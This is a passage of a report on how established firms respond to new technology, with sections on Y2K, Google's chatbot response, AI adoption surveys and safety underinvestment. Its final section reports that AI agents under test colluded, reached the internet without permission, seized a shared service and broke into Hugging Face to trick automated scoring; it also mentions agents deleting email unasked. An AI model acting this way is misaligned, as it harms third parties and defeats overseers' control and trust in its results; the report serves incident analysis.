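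The studios then concentrated on making films, and Disney launched its own streaming service only in 2019, twelve years after Netflix. An expensive early mistake may therefore cause a late response to the next change, because managers who have just lost $800 million on the internet will be wary of another proposal. Birkinshaw doubts that Disney's delay did much harm. In the industries he studied where technology changed how people used the product, he found no lasting advantage for firms that moved first and no clear penalty for those that took somewhat longer.

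A firm can also act at the right time but choose the wrong technology. Eggers has studied this in flat-panel displays, where plasma screens competed with liquid-crystal ones. Manufacturers of older televisions knew that flat panels would replace the bulky glass tube, but not which kind would prevail. Panasonic invested heavily in plasma and opened another huge factory for it around 2010. It stopped making plasma screens in 2013, after liquid-crystal screens had become cheap in large sizes as well as small ones. Choosing liquid crystal did not guarantee a profit either. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts pointed to Sony's losses in displays and argued that its managers should have prepared to leave the business.

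Christensen and colleagues accept that research on disruption has usually focused on incumbents that failed to act and has neglected those that acted wrongly. Without a count of both, nobody can say whether incumbents tend to respond too late. Mistakes from acting too early are probably easier to forget, because a company that writes off a failed venture usually survives. In Birkinshaw's sample, large losses from acting too early are at least as easy to find as large losses from acting too late.

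### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 computer problem is the best-known example of a foreseen danger that companies acted on. To save expensive memory, programmers from the 1960s onward often stored only the last two digits of the year. Many programs would therefore read 2000 as 1900, and could miscalculate interest, reject valid cards or stop working. The computer scientist Bob Bemer publicly warned about this in the 1970s, but most large companies began serious repairs only in the mid-1990s.

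Much of this delay was reasonable. Most companies expected to replace their old programs long before 2000, and repairing a program that would be out of use by then would have wasted money. By the mid-1990s it was clear that many of them would still be running. The US Commerce Department later estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001, or roughly 1 percent of one year's national output.

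The fixed date probably helped most. An executive at Kodak could always hope that film would last another five years, but managers facing the year 2000 problem knew when it would arrive, so waiting told them nothing new about its timing. Programmers also became scarcer and more expensive as the date approached. Most of the managers in charge in 1998 expected to still be there in 2000 to take the blame.

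Programmers also knew how to fix the year 2000 problem. They had to find the dates in a program, add two digits or write a rule for interpreting two-digit years, and then test the result by setting the clock forward. The work was tedious but didn't require inventing anything. By contrast, a newspaper that took the internet seriously in 1995 could not have known which kind of website would make money. A fixed deadline for an AI safety rule would be less effective if nobody knew how to comply with the rule.

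Disclosure rules came later, in August 1998, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, told public companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and backup plans. Bank regulators went further: they set deadlines for testing and inspected the results. Many large companies had begun work years earlier, so these rules cannot explain why they started, but the rules did make it harder for a slow company to hide its lack of progress. In October 1998 Congress also passed a law that gave some legal protection to companies that shared information about their readiness. Without it, a company might have kept quiet about a problem for fear that the admission would be used in court.

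Fear of lawsuits gave directors another reason to act, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. In July 1999 Congress limited liability by giving companies time to repair a fault before a customer could sue. Some companies might have relaxed then if liability had been their main motive, but most large ones had nearly finished.

Dates and laws aside, the problem was also easier than a technological discontinuity because repairing a bank's software did not reduce any product's sales, threaten any division or require managers to change their minds about where profits came from. The case therefore shows that large firms can act on a forecast that does not conflict with their existing business. It is weak evidence about whether a deadline would have been enough for Kodak or Nokia.

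Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money spent on preparation was wasted. Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States and had few serious failures. Many small firms had planned to fix problems only as they appeared, and most of them managed well enough. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005, for reasons like these, that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

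These comparisons probably exaggerate the waste. Countries that started late often had fewer old custom-built programs and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for American customers. Some of the money bought computers that companies would soon have needed anyway. Some faults also got through, including one at a laboratory in Sheffield, England, which gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome because its computer miscalculated their ages.

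A repair can also be worth buying even if it usually turns out to be unnecessary. If a bank pays 1 million to remove a 5 percent chance of losing 30 million, it avoids an expected loss of 1.5 million, even though nothing would have gone wrong in 95 cases out of 100. Spending on payment systems, power stations and hospitals was easy to justify this way. It was harder to justify checking every minor office program, but managers had a personal reason to do it because their superiors would blame them for a failure and not for an unneeded test. Some of the spending was therefore probably excessive.

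### Where late responses are more and less common

The evidence does not support the claim that most established firms respond too late. It also does not settle whether they respond too late more often than too early, because no study has measured both mistakes in the same firms and compared their costs. The evidence is better on which conditions make a late response more or less likely.

Late responses seem to be less common when incumbents own something entrants need and when the technology takes decades to develop. The large drug companies had both advantages. Incumbents also act sooner when they have more experience in closely related markets, as the disk-drive data show, and when they are convinced the old product will become obsolete. In a working paper for the Marketing Science Institute, Chandy and other colleagues found that dominant firms pursue a radical technology more aggressively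 when they expect it to replace the existing one than when they expect it to improve the existing one. They advise employees seeking change at such a firm to talk about obsolescence, and advise small competitors to avoid the subject.

Established firms are more likely to respond late when the new product first sells to people they do not serve, earns less than the old one, and has no known arrival date. Industry leaders may be more prone to this than other established firms, although the evidence for that difference comes mostly from case studies.

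How much a delay harms a firm depends on how fast its market changes. Microsoft took three to four years to respond to its rivals in both phones and cloud computing, which was too long only in phones. An established firm that has always taken four years to respond may therefore have a good record until it faces a market that changes in two.

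## How established firms are responding to AI agents

AI agents may replace the products of established firms that sell software, search, consulting or IT services, as the digital camera replaced film. Firms that buy agents, such as banks and mining companies, keep their products but change how they do the work. These buyers usually have more time to respond, because being late will at first only leave them with higher costs than their competitors, while a firm whose product can be replaced could lose its market by responding late.

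### Software companies and the price per user

Most business software companies charge for each user, so they lose revenue if agents let customers manage with fewer people. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that agents had helped his company cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. A customer that made the same cut would need about 4,000 fewer licenses for Salesforce's support software.

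Suppose a customer pays a software company 100 a month per license for 1,000 support workers, and 80 of that is profit. If agents let the customer manage with 600 workers, the software company loses 32,000 a month in profit. If each of the other 400 workers handled 400 conversations a month, agents now handle those 160,000 conversations. If the software company sells the agents at 2 per conversation and pays 1 for computing, it makes a profit of 160,000, five times what it lost. If competition drives the price down to 1.10, it makes only 16,000, half of what it lost. Selling agents could therefore be much more or much less profitable than selling licenses, depending on how many other firms can offer a similar agent, a problem Kodak also had with digital cameras.

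Salesforce began selling its own agents in October 2024 for $2 a conversation. In 2025 it also began offering them at 10 cents per action or under per-user licenses, which make bills more predictable. Its smaller rival Intercom charges 99 cents for each customer question that its agent resolves. Microsoft stayed closer to the old per-user model when it launched Copilot, its assistant for office software, in 2023 at $30 per user a month. Copilot is a hybrid product, like Kodak's Photo CD, because it adds the new technology to a product that customers still buy in the old way.

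Investors have reacted to the threat from AI agents, whereas securities analysts largely ignored the threat from digital photography. In early February 2026, days after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude agent do legal and other office work, shares in the information companies Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer each fell more than 10 percent in a day. Later that month, IBM's shares fell 13 percent in a day after Anthropic described how its coding agent could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM mainframes run. These falls show that investors expected lower profits, but they do not show that the companies had responded late.

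Customers can also use agents to write software they would otherwise have bought. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. That figure includes organizations that skipped only a single feature, but it suggests that software companies face competition from their own customers as well as from AI developers.

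Consulting firms are in a more comfortable position for now. Agents can do some of the analysis that consultants bill for, but clients also pay consultants to help them adopt agents. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, describes an influx of this business. This resilience could be an illusion, because demand for help with adoption will shrink once clients have learned to use agents.

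### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had the technology for a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. Its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. In May 2021 the company demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA, but it did not release LaMDA as a consumer product. According to The Wall Street Journal, two of the engineers behind the chatbot, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release it, and founded Character.AI. Frustrated engineers at disk-drive manufacturers had also left to start their own companies.

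Google had at least two reasons to hold LaMDA back. A chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce searches that carry advertisements, Google's main source of revenue. Chatbots also gave false answers, and Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, but the risk to Google's reputation was real. When Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement showed it giving a wrong answer about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

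Google responded quickly to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories the following month. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of AI models, although only selected users had access to it. Google's revenue from search advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to about $224 billion in 2025.

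Google's response is a counterexample to the claim that incumbents cannot respond to a technology that threatens their main product. But it fits the narrower finding that incumbents do better when they own complementary assets. Google had data centers, its own AI chips, billions of users and enough profit to pay for years of research.

The replacement effect also explains the timing fairly well, because holding back a chatbot protected Google's search business only until another company released a good one. OpenAI had been selling access to a capable language model since 2020, so Google could arguably have foreseen this.

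Google did lose something by waiting. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, some of whom might have used a Google chatbot if it had come first. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Whether the delay was an underreaction depends on how much search revenue and reputation Google would have lost by releasing a chatbot early, which is not known. It is also too early to call the response a success, since Kodak led its new market for a while too.

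### How many firms use AI

Official statistics show that AI use has grown quickly among buyers. The table's figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* and the British statistics office ONS. The American figures are Census Bureau data quoted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

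| Country | Earlier share of firms using AI | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% (spring 2026) |
| Germany | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| United Kingdom | 12% (September 2023) | 35% (June 2026) |
| United States | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Canada | 12.2% (spring 2025) | 19.2% (spring 2026) |

The countries' figures are hard to compare because the German and British ones leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, while the American and Canadian ones include them. Canada's survey also covers only AI used to produce goods or deliver services. The US Census Bureau asked a similar question until November 2025, when it began asking about AI used in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes to the old question in September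 2025. About 30 percent answered yes to the new one by February 2026, and 40.7 percent by October. On October 19, 2026, the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order.

Some surveys give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates from late 2025 that ranged from 18 percent in the Census survey to 78 percent in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The Atlanta figure is higher partly because it weights each firm by its number of employees. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and 99 firms with one employee each do not, 1 percent of firms use AI but 90 percent of employees work at a firm that does.

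But weighting explains only a small part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applied the same weighting to the Census data and got 32 percent. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. The Atlanta survey asks senior executives, who may count any use of AI anywhere in the firm. The Census survey is much larger, with about 117,000 responses, but only around 10 percent of the firms contacted replied.

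The surveys agree more closely that most firms do little with AI. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) describes adoption as "wide but shallow". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 percent use it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create any. In Britain, only 10 percent of the firms that use AI told ONS that they use it extensively. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

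There is also some evidence that older firms are slower to adopt AI, but it does not show that incumbents are slower than newcomers in the same market. In Canada, 15 percent of businesses more than 20 years old used AI, compared with 25 percent of those between 3 and 10 years old, and Yotzov and colleagues also found lower use at older firms. But older firms may be more common in industries where AI is less useful, such as farming, where 4.5 percent of Canadian businesses use it. Market leaders are also usually large as well as old, and larger firms use AI more than smaller ones in almost every survey.

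### How many firms use agents

None of these official figures measures the use of agents that complete work. The closest is Statistics Canada's category "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28.2 percent of businesses using AI, or about 5 percent of all Canadian businesses, reported using. Many of these are probably simple programs that answer customers' questions. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey of 3,500 businesses, asked about agents between February and May 2025. According to Technopolis Group, which helped carry out the survey, 16 percent of businesses used some kind of AI, and agents were the least used kind.

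Surveys of executives report much higher adoption. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) found in the same spring that 35 percent of 2,102 respondents in 116 countries worked at organizations that had adopted agents, and another 44 percent at organizations that planned to. The 35 percent figure is hard to believe as a measure of firms in general, because it is twice the share that British officials found using AI of any kind. Executives who answer a long survey about AI are likely to come from firms that are interested in it. MIT Sloan Management Review conducted the research with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sponsored it and sells advice on adopting AI.

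The respondents also seem to have used the word "agent" loosely. Only 14 percent said that AI systems at their organization worked independently of people, and 10 percent said that the systems had authority to make decisions. Ransbotham and colleagues note that software vendors are adding agents to products that companies already own. A company can therefore "adopt" agents when a vendor updates a program, without changing any of its work.

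More recent surveys suggest large firms are moving ahead. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 percent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents in 2026, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller firms stayed at 22 percent. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 48 percent said agents could start and complete tasks that span several workflows. IBM sells AI systems and McKinsey sells advice about them, and executives in charge of AI have reason to describe their programs favorably.

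*Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that even among large and growing Canadian companies that sell software to businesses, only 44 percent of executives said their company had adopted agents. Together, these surveys suggest that agents complete substantial work at a minority of large firms and at a small share of all firms. For a better estimate, a statistics office would need to ask firms whether AI carries out whole tasks, and how many.

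### Failed pilots and abandoned projects

In the most widely quoted finding on AI projects, MIT's Project NANDA reported in 2025 that about 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that the main obstacle is the organization, not the quality of the models. He says a project has to pass six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to the firm's systems, setting up oversight, redesigning the work, getting people to use it and producing a financial result. If 60 percent of the projects that reach each stage pass it, fewer than 5 percent pass all six.

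This arithmetic shows that a series of ordinary difficulties could produce a very high failure rate, but not that it did. Many other rates would give the same total, and Costa calls his own illustrative. He also works for HCLTech, an IT services company that benefits if customers believe they need help with deployment. And pilots are experiments, so many are too small or too short to affect a company's profit even if they go well.

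*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 138 recorded conference talks by people who build agent systems. Several projects had failed because the agent did not meet a business need, and others had run into unreliable tools, slow responses and errors that reduced users' trust. Teams increasingly responded by starting agents on simple tasks and gradually giving them more autonomy. The talks date from September 2024 to September 2025, so some of the technical problems may have eased since.

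Large companies have described similar mistakes. In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) reports that the technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents and learned little about results from the count. Salesforce cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan began more narrowly. Its invoices are complicated because the price of a load depends on the by-products in it, so it used agents to process about $500 million in invoices for a single product over six months. It reported significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

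*'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. Abandoning a project can be sensible, because ending a poor experiment saves money. In IBM's survey, 96 percent of the executives whose firms got the most from AI said they stop or reduce investment in projects that fail to deliver, compared with 46 percent of the others. The survey does not show that stopping bad projects caused the better results, but firms that rarely stop them are probably learning less for the money they spend.

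### Profits, routines, beliefs and fear

The wish to protect existing profits plausibly explains why sellers delay, but not why most buyers do. A bank that uses agents to check documents loses no customers by doing so and, like Arrow's monopolist, still gains from making the same product at lower cost. The exceptions are firms that charge for their employees' time, such as law firms. Sellers do face pressure on per-user prices, but no study has yet measured how much this delays them. Igami did measure this kind of delay for disk drives. Salesforce and Google have both launched products that could reduce their existing sales.

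The evidence for routines is the strongest of the four. Peck reports that individuals often say AI makes them more productive while their companies see no results. One executive at a private dinner had inherited a $10 million bill for AI with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. This looks like routine rigidity, because the company has committed the money but works much as it did before. Software engineers, for example, now write code faster but take as long as ever to decide what to write.

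Anthropic's filing to go public also lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. The filing adds little evidence, because an AI developer has an interest in blaming slow adoption on its customers rather than its product.

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, provides better evidence that a firm's earlier changes affect how it adopts AI. He used American job advertisements to test whether firms that had moved to remote work during the pandemic later adopted more generative AI. Such firms might already have been more modern, so he compared firms that faced different pressure to offer remote work because of what other employers in their labor markets offered. An increase of 10 percentage points in a firm's share of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024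 by 0.4 percentage points.

Schubert argues that remote work led firms to invest in digital systems and hire technical and managerial staff, who then made AI easier to introduce. However, the effect was larger at firms that had ordered employees back to the office. He suggests that remote work had gone badly at these firms, which gave them more reason to automate. Part of the effect may therefore come from a greater need to automate rather than from skills gained through remote work. The data also end in September 2024, before most firms had tried agents, and a firm may mention AI in a job advertisement without using it.

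The best data on firms' beliefs about AI are forecasts of their own use of it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared how many firms expected to use AI with how many did so six months later. According to TechInformed, firms in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did. Firms can now predict their own use of AI six months ahead, but this is weak evidence that they understand its effect on their industry.

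Executives' longer-term forecasts disagree. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over three years. But in a Deloitte survey that Lazzaro cites, 74 percent of leaders expected nearly half of their business processes to be redesigned around agents within four years, and only 16 percent said they were prepared. Redesigning half a company's processes for a gain of 1 or 2 percent would seldom be worthwhile, so at least one group is probably wrong, unless the gains arrive much later. In Canada, 40 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, and some of them are surely right. Nobody appears to have tested whether managers' beliefs about agents predict when their firms adopt them, as Kaplan did for optical technology.

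Fear of being held responsible delays some projects. Hornby told Peck that companies that might be liable for an agent's mistakes are "just stopping the activity". A bank, for instance, might have to pay if an agent bought something a customer did not want. In Canada, 30 percent of businesses with 100 or more employees named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier to using AI, compared with 13.4 percent of all businesses. This fear is mostly caution about a real risk, unlike the fear at Nokia, where managers hid bad news from their superiors.

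The idea that fear is distorting reports about AI agents still rests on an analogy with Nokia, but the conditions for such distortion exist. An executive recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30 percent of their executives because they "can't make the jump into AI". Managers who might lose their jobs over slow progress have a reason to exaggerate how much they have made. Large firms may also find exaggeration harder to detect, since ONS found that they were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI. A chief executive who was misinformed, as Nokia's leaders were, might believe that agents are already doing work that employees still do by hand.

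### When a buyer should wait

According to Ransbotham and colleagues, a buyer that invests too early may own an outdated system, while one that waits too long may lose an advantage. Waiting has option value if prices are falling and models are improving, but much less if the firm needs a long time to learn how to use agents.

Suppose a firm could use agents to process invoices. The software costs 60 today but will cost 20 in a year. The firm also has to put its records in order, decide who approves unusual cases and train its staff. Together, these preparations cost 40 and take a year. Once everything is ready, the firm saves 30 a year.

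| | Total cost | Savings begin |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the software and reorganize now | 100 | After one year |
| Reorganize now and buy the software in a year | 60 | After one year |
| Wait a year to do either | 60 | After two years |

The best choice is to reorganize now and wait for the software's price to fall before buying it. This saves 40 compared with doing both now. Compared with doing both later, it gains an extra year's savings of 30, less the interest on spending 40 a year earlier.

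This conclusion depends on the preparation costing as much next year as it does now. If next year's agents could put the records in order themselves, the preparation might cost only 5. The firm would then save 35 by waiting and lose 30, so it should postpone both. Costa argues that waiting is right if the models are the obstacle, but very expensive if the organization is. He also expects the organizational obstacles to shrink as the software improves, however, which weakens his case for hurrying. Schubert's results suggest that earlier preparation helps, but they cannot show how much of that preparation better agents will make unnecessary.

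The example also assumes that the firm knows how to reorganize before it has used an agent, but a firm usually has to try one to find out. A trial on the scale of Freeport's, with one product and a clear measure of success, is a cheap way to learn and can be worthwhile even for a firm that is right to postpone a larger investment.

A trial is worth much less if the firm does nothing with the result. In IBM's survey, 29 percent of executives said their organizations quickly adjust decisions and resources when performance measures point to a possible improvement, while 40 percent said they discuss the decision but delay action. Seventy-five percent of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. Some of those checks will have prevented expensive mistakes. But a firm that needs a year to act on what it learns cannot safely wait until agents are cheap and reliable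 to start testing them.

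## Whether firms invest too little in AI safety

Safety investment is the money, staff and time a firm puts into preventing harm from AI systems, including security, testing and monitoring. A firm that adopts AI agents keeps most of the gain from using them, but much of the benefit of making them safe goes to other people. If a hospital's agent leaks medical records, for example, the patients suffer as well as the hospital. A firm may therefore invest the amount that is best for itself and still invest too little for society.

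Suppose an accident would cost 100, of which the firm would bear 20 and other people would bear 80. Economists call the part that falls on other people an externality. A safeguard that costs 5 would cut the probability of the accident by 15 percentage points. It is worth 15 to society but only 3 to the firm, so the firm doesn't buy it. If a new liability law raises the firm's share to 40, the safeguard is worth 6 to the firm, which buys it. The firm buys the safeguard only if it bears more than a third of the accident's total cost.

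When the firm's share is 20, it judges its own interest correctly by declining the safeguard, so it is not underreacting. It would be underreacting if it misjudged its own loss. Suppose its share is 40 but its managers think the safeguard would cut the probability by only 10 points. They value it at 4 and decline it, even though buying it would have benefited the firm. Heavier liability can sometimes make up for this mistake, since at a share of 60 the same managers would value the safeguard at 6 and buy it. But if they think it would cut the probability by only 2 points, they will decline it even if the firm must pay for the whole accident.

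Safety is also harder to judge than a new product because no one sees the accidents it prevents. If a safeguard cuts the chance of an accident in a given year from 20 percent to 5 percent, a firm without it will avoid an accident in four years out of five. A manager who cancels the safeguard will usually appear to have saved money, while one who buys it cannot show that it prevented an accident. For the same reason, people still argue about whether the Year 2000 computer repairs were necessary.

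### How managers misjudge their own risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger disaster of January 1986, in which the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had seen seals in the booster rockets erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to treat the departure as normal.

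The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters argued for a delay because of the freezing weather. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then anyone urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but that was weak evidence that the next one would. Even if each flight had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen more than a third of the time.

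Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers believed the launch was safe and had not knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule, which makes Challenger a case of misjudgment more than of weak incentives. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Their own case studies cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster, as they concede, because an organization that bends a rule for twenty years without an accident seldom attracts an investigation.

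Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied near misses, in which luck helps to prevent a failure. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

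Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. In follow-up experiments described by Newswise, both members of the public and professional risk experts bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate for a hurricane if they had escaped damage by luck.

A near miss should often have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer expects AI agents to escape from one test in 1,000 and half of those escapes to cause harm, which makes the expected chance of harm 1 in 2,000 per test. Agents then escape from 5 of the next 100 tests but do no harm. Even if this persuades the developer that only a tenth of escapes are harmful, its estimate of the chance of harm should rise tenfold, to about 1 in 200 per test.

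Some people do become more careful after a near miss. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that people are more likely to take precautions if they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than if they see it as a disaster avoided. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed: *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of farm safety, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more cautious and other research in which they had the opposite effect. Leaders may be able to influence how people respond. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA’s tragedies* reports that NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency.

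People also make better choices about rare dangers when they know the odds. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) told participants the probability and cost of a hurricane and let them buy insurance over several periods. Sixty-three percent behaved as standard rational choice theory predicts. A firm deciding how closely to monitor an AI agent has no such figures, so it can more easily rely on a feeling of safety.

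The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins proposed a broader theory in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organization unprepared even though its members had all the information they needed to foresee it. Their main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which followed years of official warnings about weak airline security. They blame optimism, information scattered among departments, and interest groups that gain from inaction, such as airlines that resisted the cost of stricter screening. The airlines' resistance partly reflects an externality, since most of the harm from an attack falls on others. Hindsight is a serious problem for this theory too.

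### Firms that use AI

Firms that use AI can harm their customers, but they also bear large losses themselves, especially from cyberattacks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) cites an estimate that one attack cost the retailer Marks and Spencer more than £300 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the centre's conclusion that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses that they found in minutes, such as a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

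NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. This is the best evidence that firms underreact to AI risks to their own profits, because the weaknesses were familiar and the remedies already existed.

This evidence is not conclusive, however. The agency described only attacks it had seen, so its account leaves out firms that neglected security and were not attacked. Some preventable attacks are also not worth the cost of preventing. If better security costs £3 million a year and an attack would cost £300 million, the firm gains only if the security cuts the yearly chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. A firm that reasonably estimated a reduction of half a point in 2024 was right not to buy it. If cheap agents have since tripled the number of attacks, the same security may now cut the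 chance by 1.5 points, in which case the firm should buy it.

There is less evidence about how well firms monitor their own AI systems. The 2025 report on the cost of data breaches by IBM, which sells security products, covered 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. The second figure would be little evidence that missing controls contribute to breaches if nearly all organizations without a breach lacked them too.

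Poor incident reporting makes misjudgment more likely. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 killed and injured several hospital patients. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) blames overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators for the repeated failure to take these incidents seriously. A user who sees one strange failure can easily take it for a fluke, but a manufacturer that receives ten similar reports should recognize a pattern. The same applies to AI agents that delete email without permission, as some already have. But a firm that reports such an incident risks embarrassment, and most of the benefit goes to other users. Firms will therefore probably report too few incidents even if they judge their own risks correctly.

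### What developers spend on safety

Companies that build advanced AI have no agreed definition of safety spending, so outsiders cannot reliably compare how much they spend. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 40 study how to keep models under control, 60 protect its computers from intruders and 50 check whether products comply with the law. It could truthfully say that 4 percent or 15 percent of its staff work on safety, depending on which groups it counts. A safety test can also help make a product more useful, which makes the cost of the test hard to classify.

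The available figures are therefore incomplete. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use one-fifth of the computing power it had secured to date for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. The promise covered one kind of research at one company, so it is a poor measure of OpenAI's total spending on safety.

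The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The estimate is several years old, covers universities as well as companies, and leaves out unpublished work. Figures like this can't show whether developers spend too little, because that depends on how much harm an additional dollar would prevent. Incidents are more informative because they show which precautions were missing and what harm resulted.

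### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

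OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26. It describes several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The message board remained in use |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
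| July 5 | Agents had taken control of a software service that they shared | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Agents had entered OpenAI's own systems, and the activity was probably linked to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, contained the agents and told the public on July 21 |

Agents found another way onto the internet on July 8, one day after testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was responsible.

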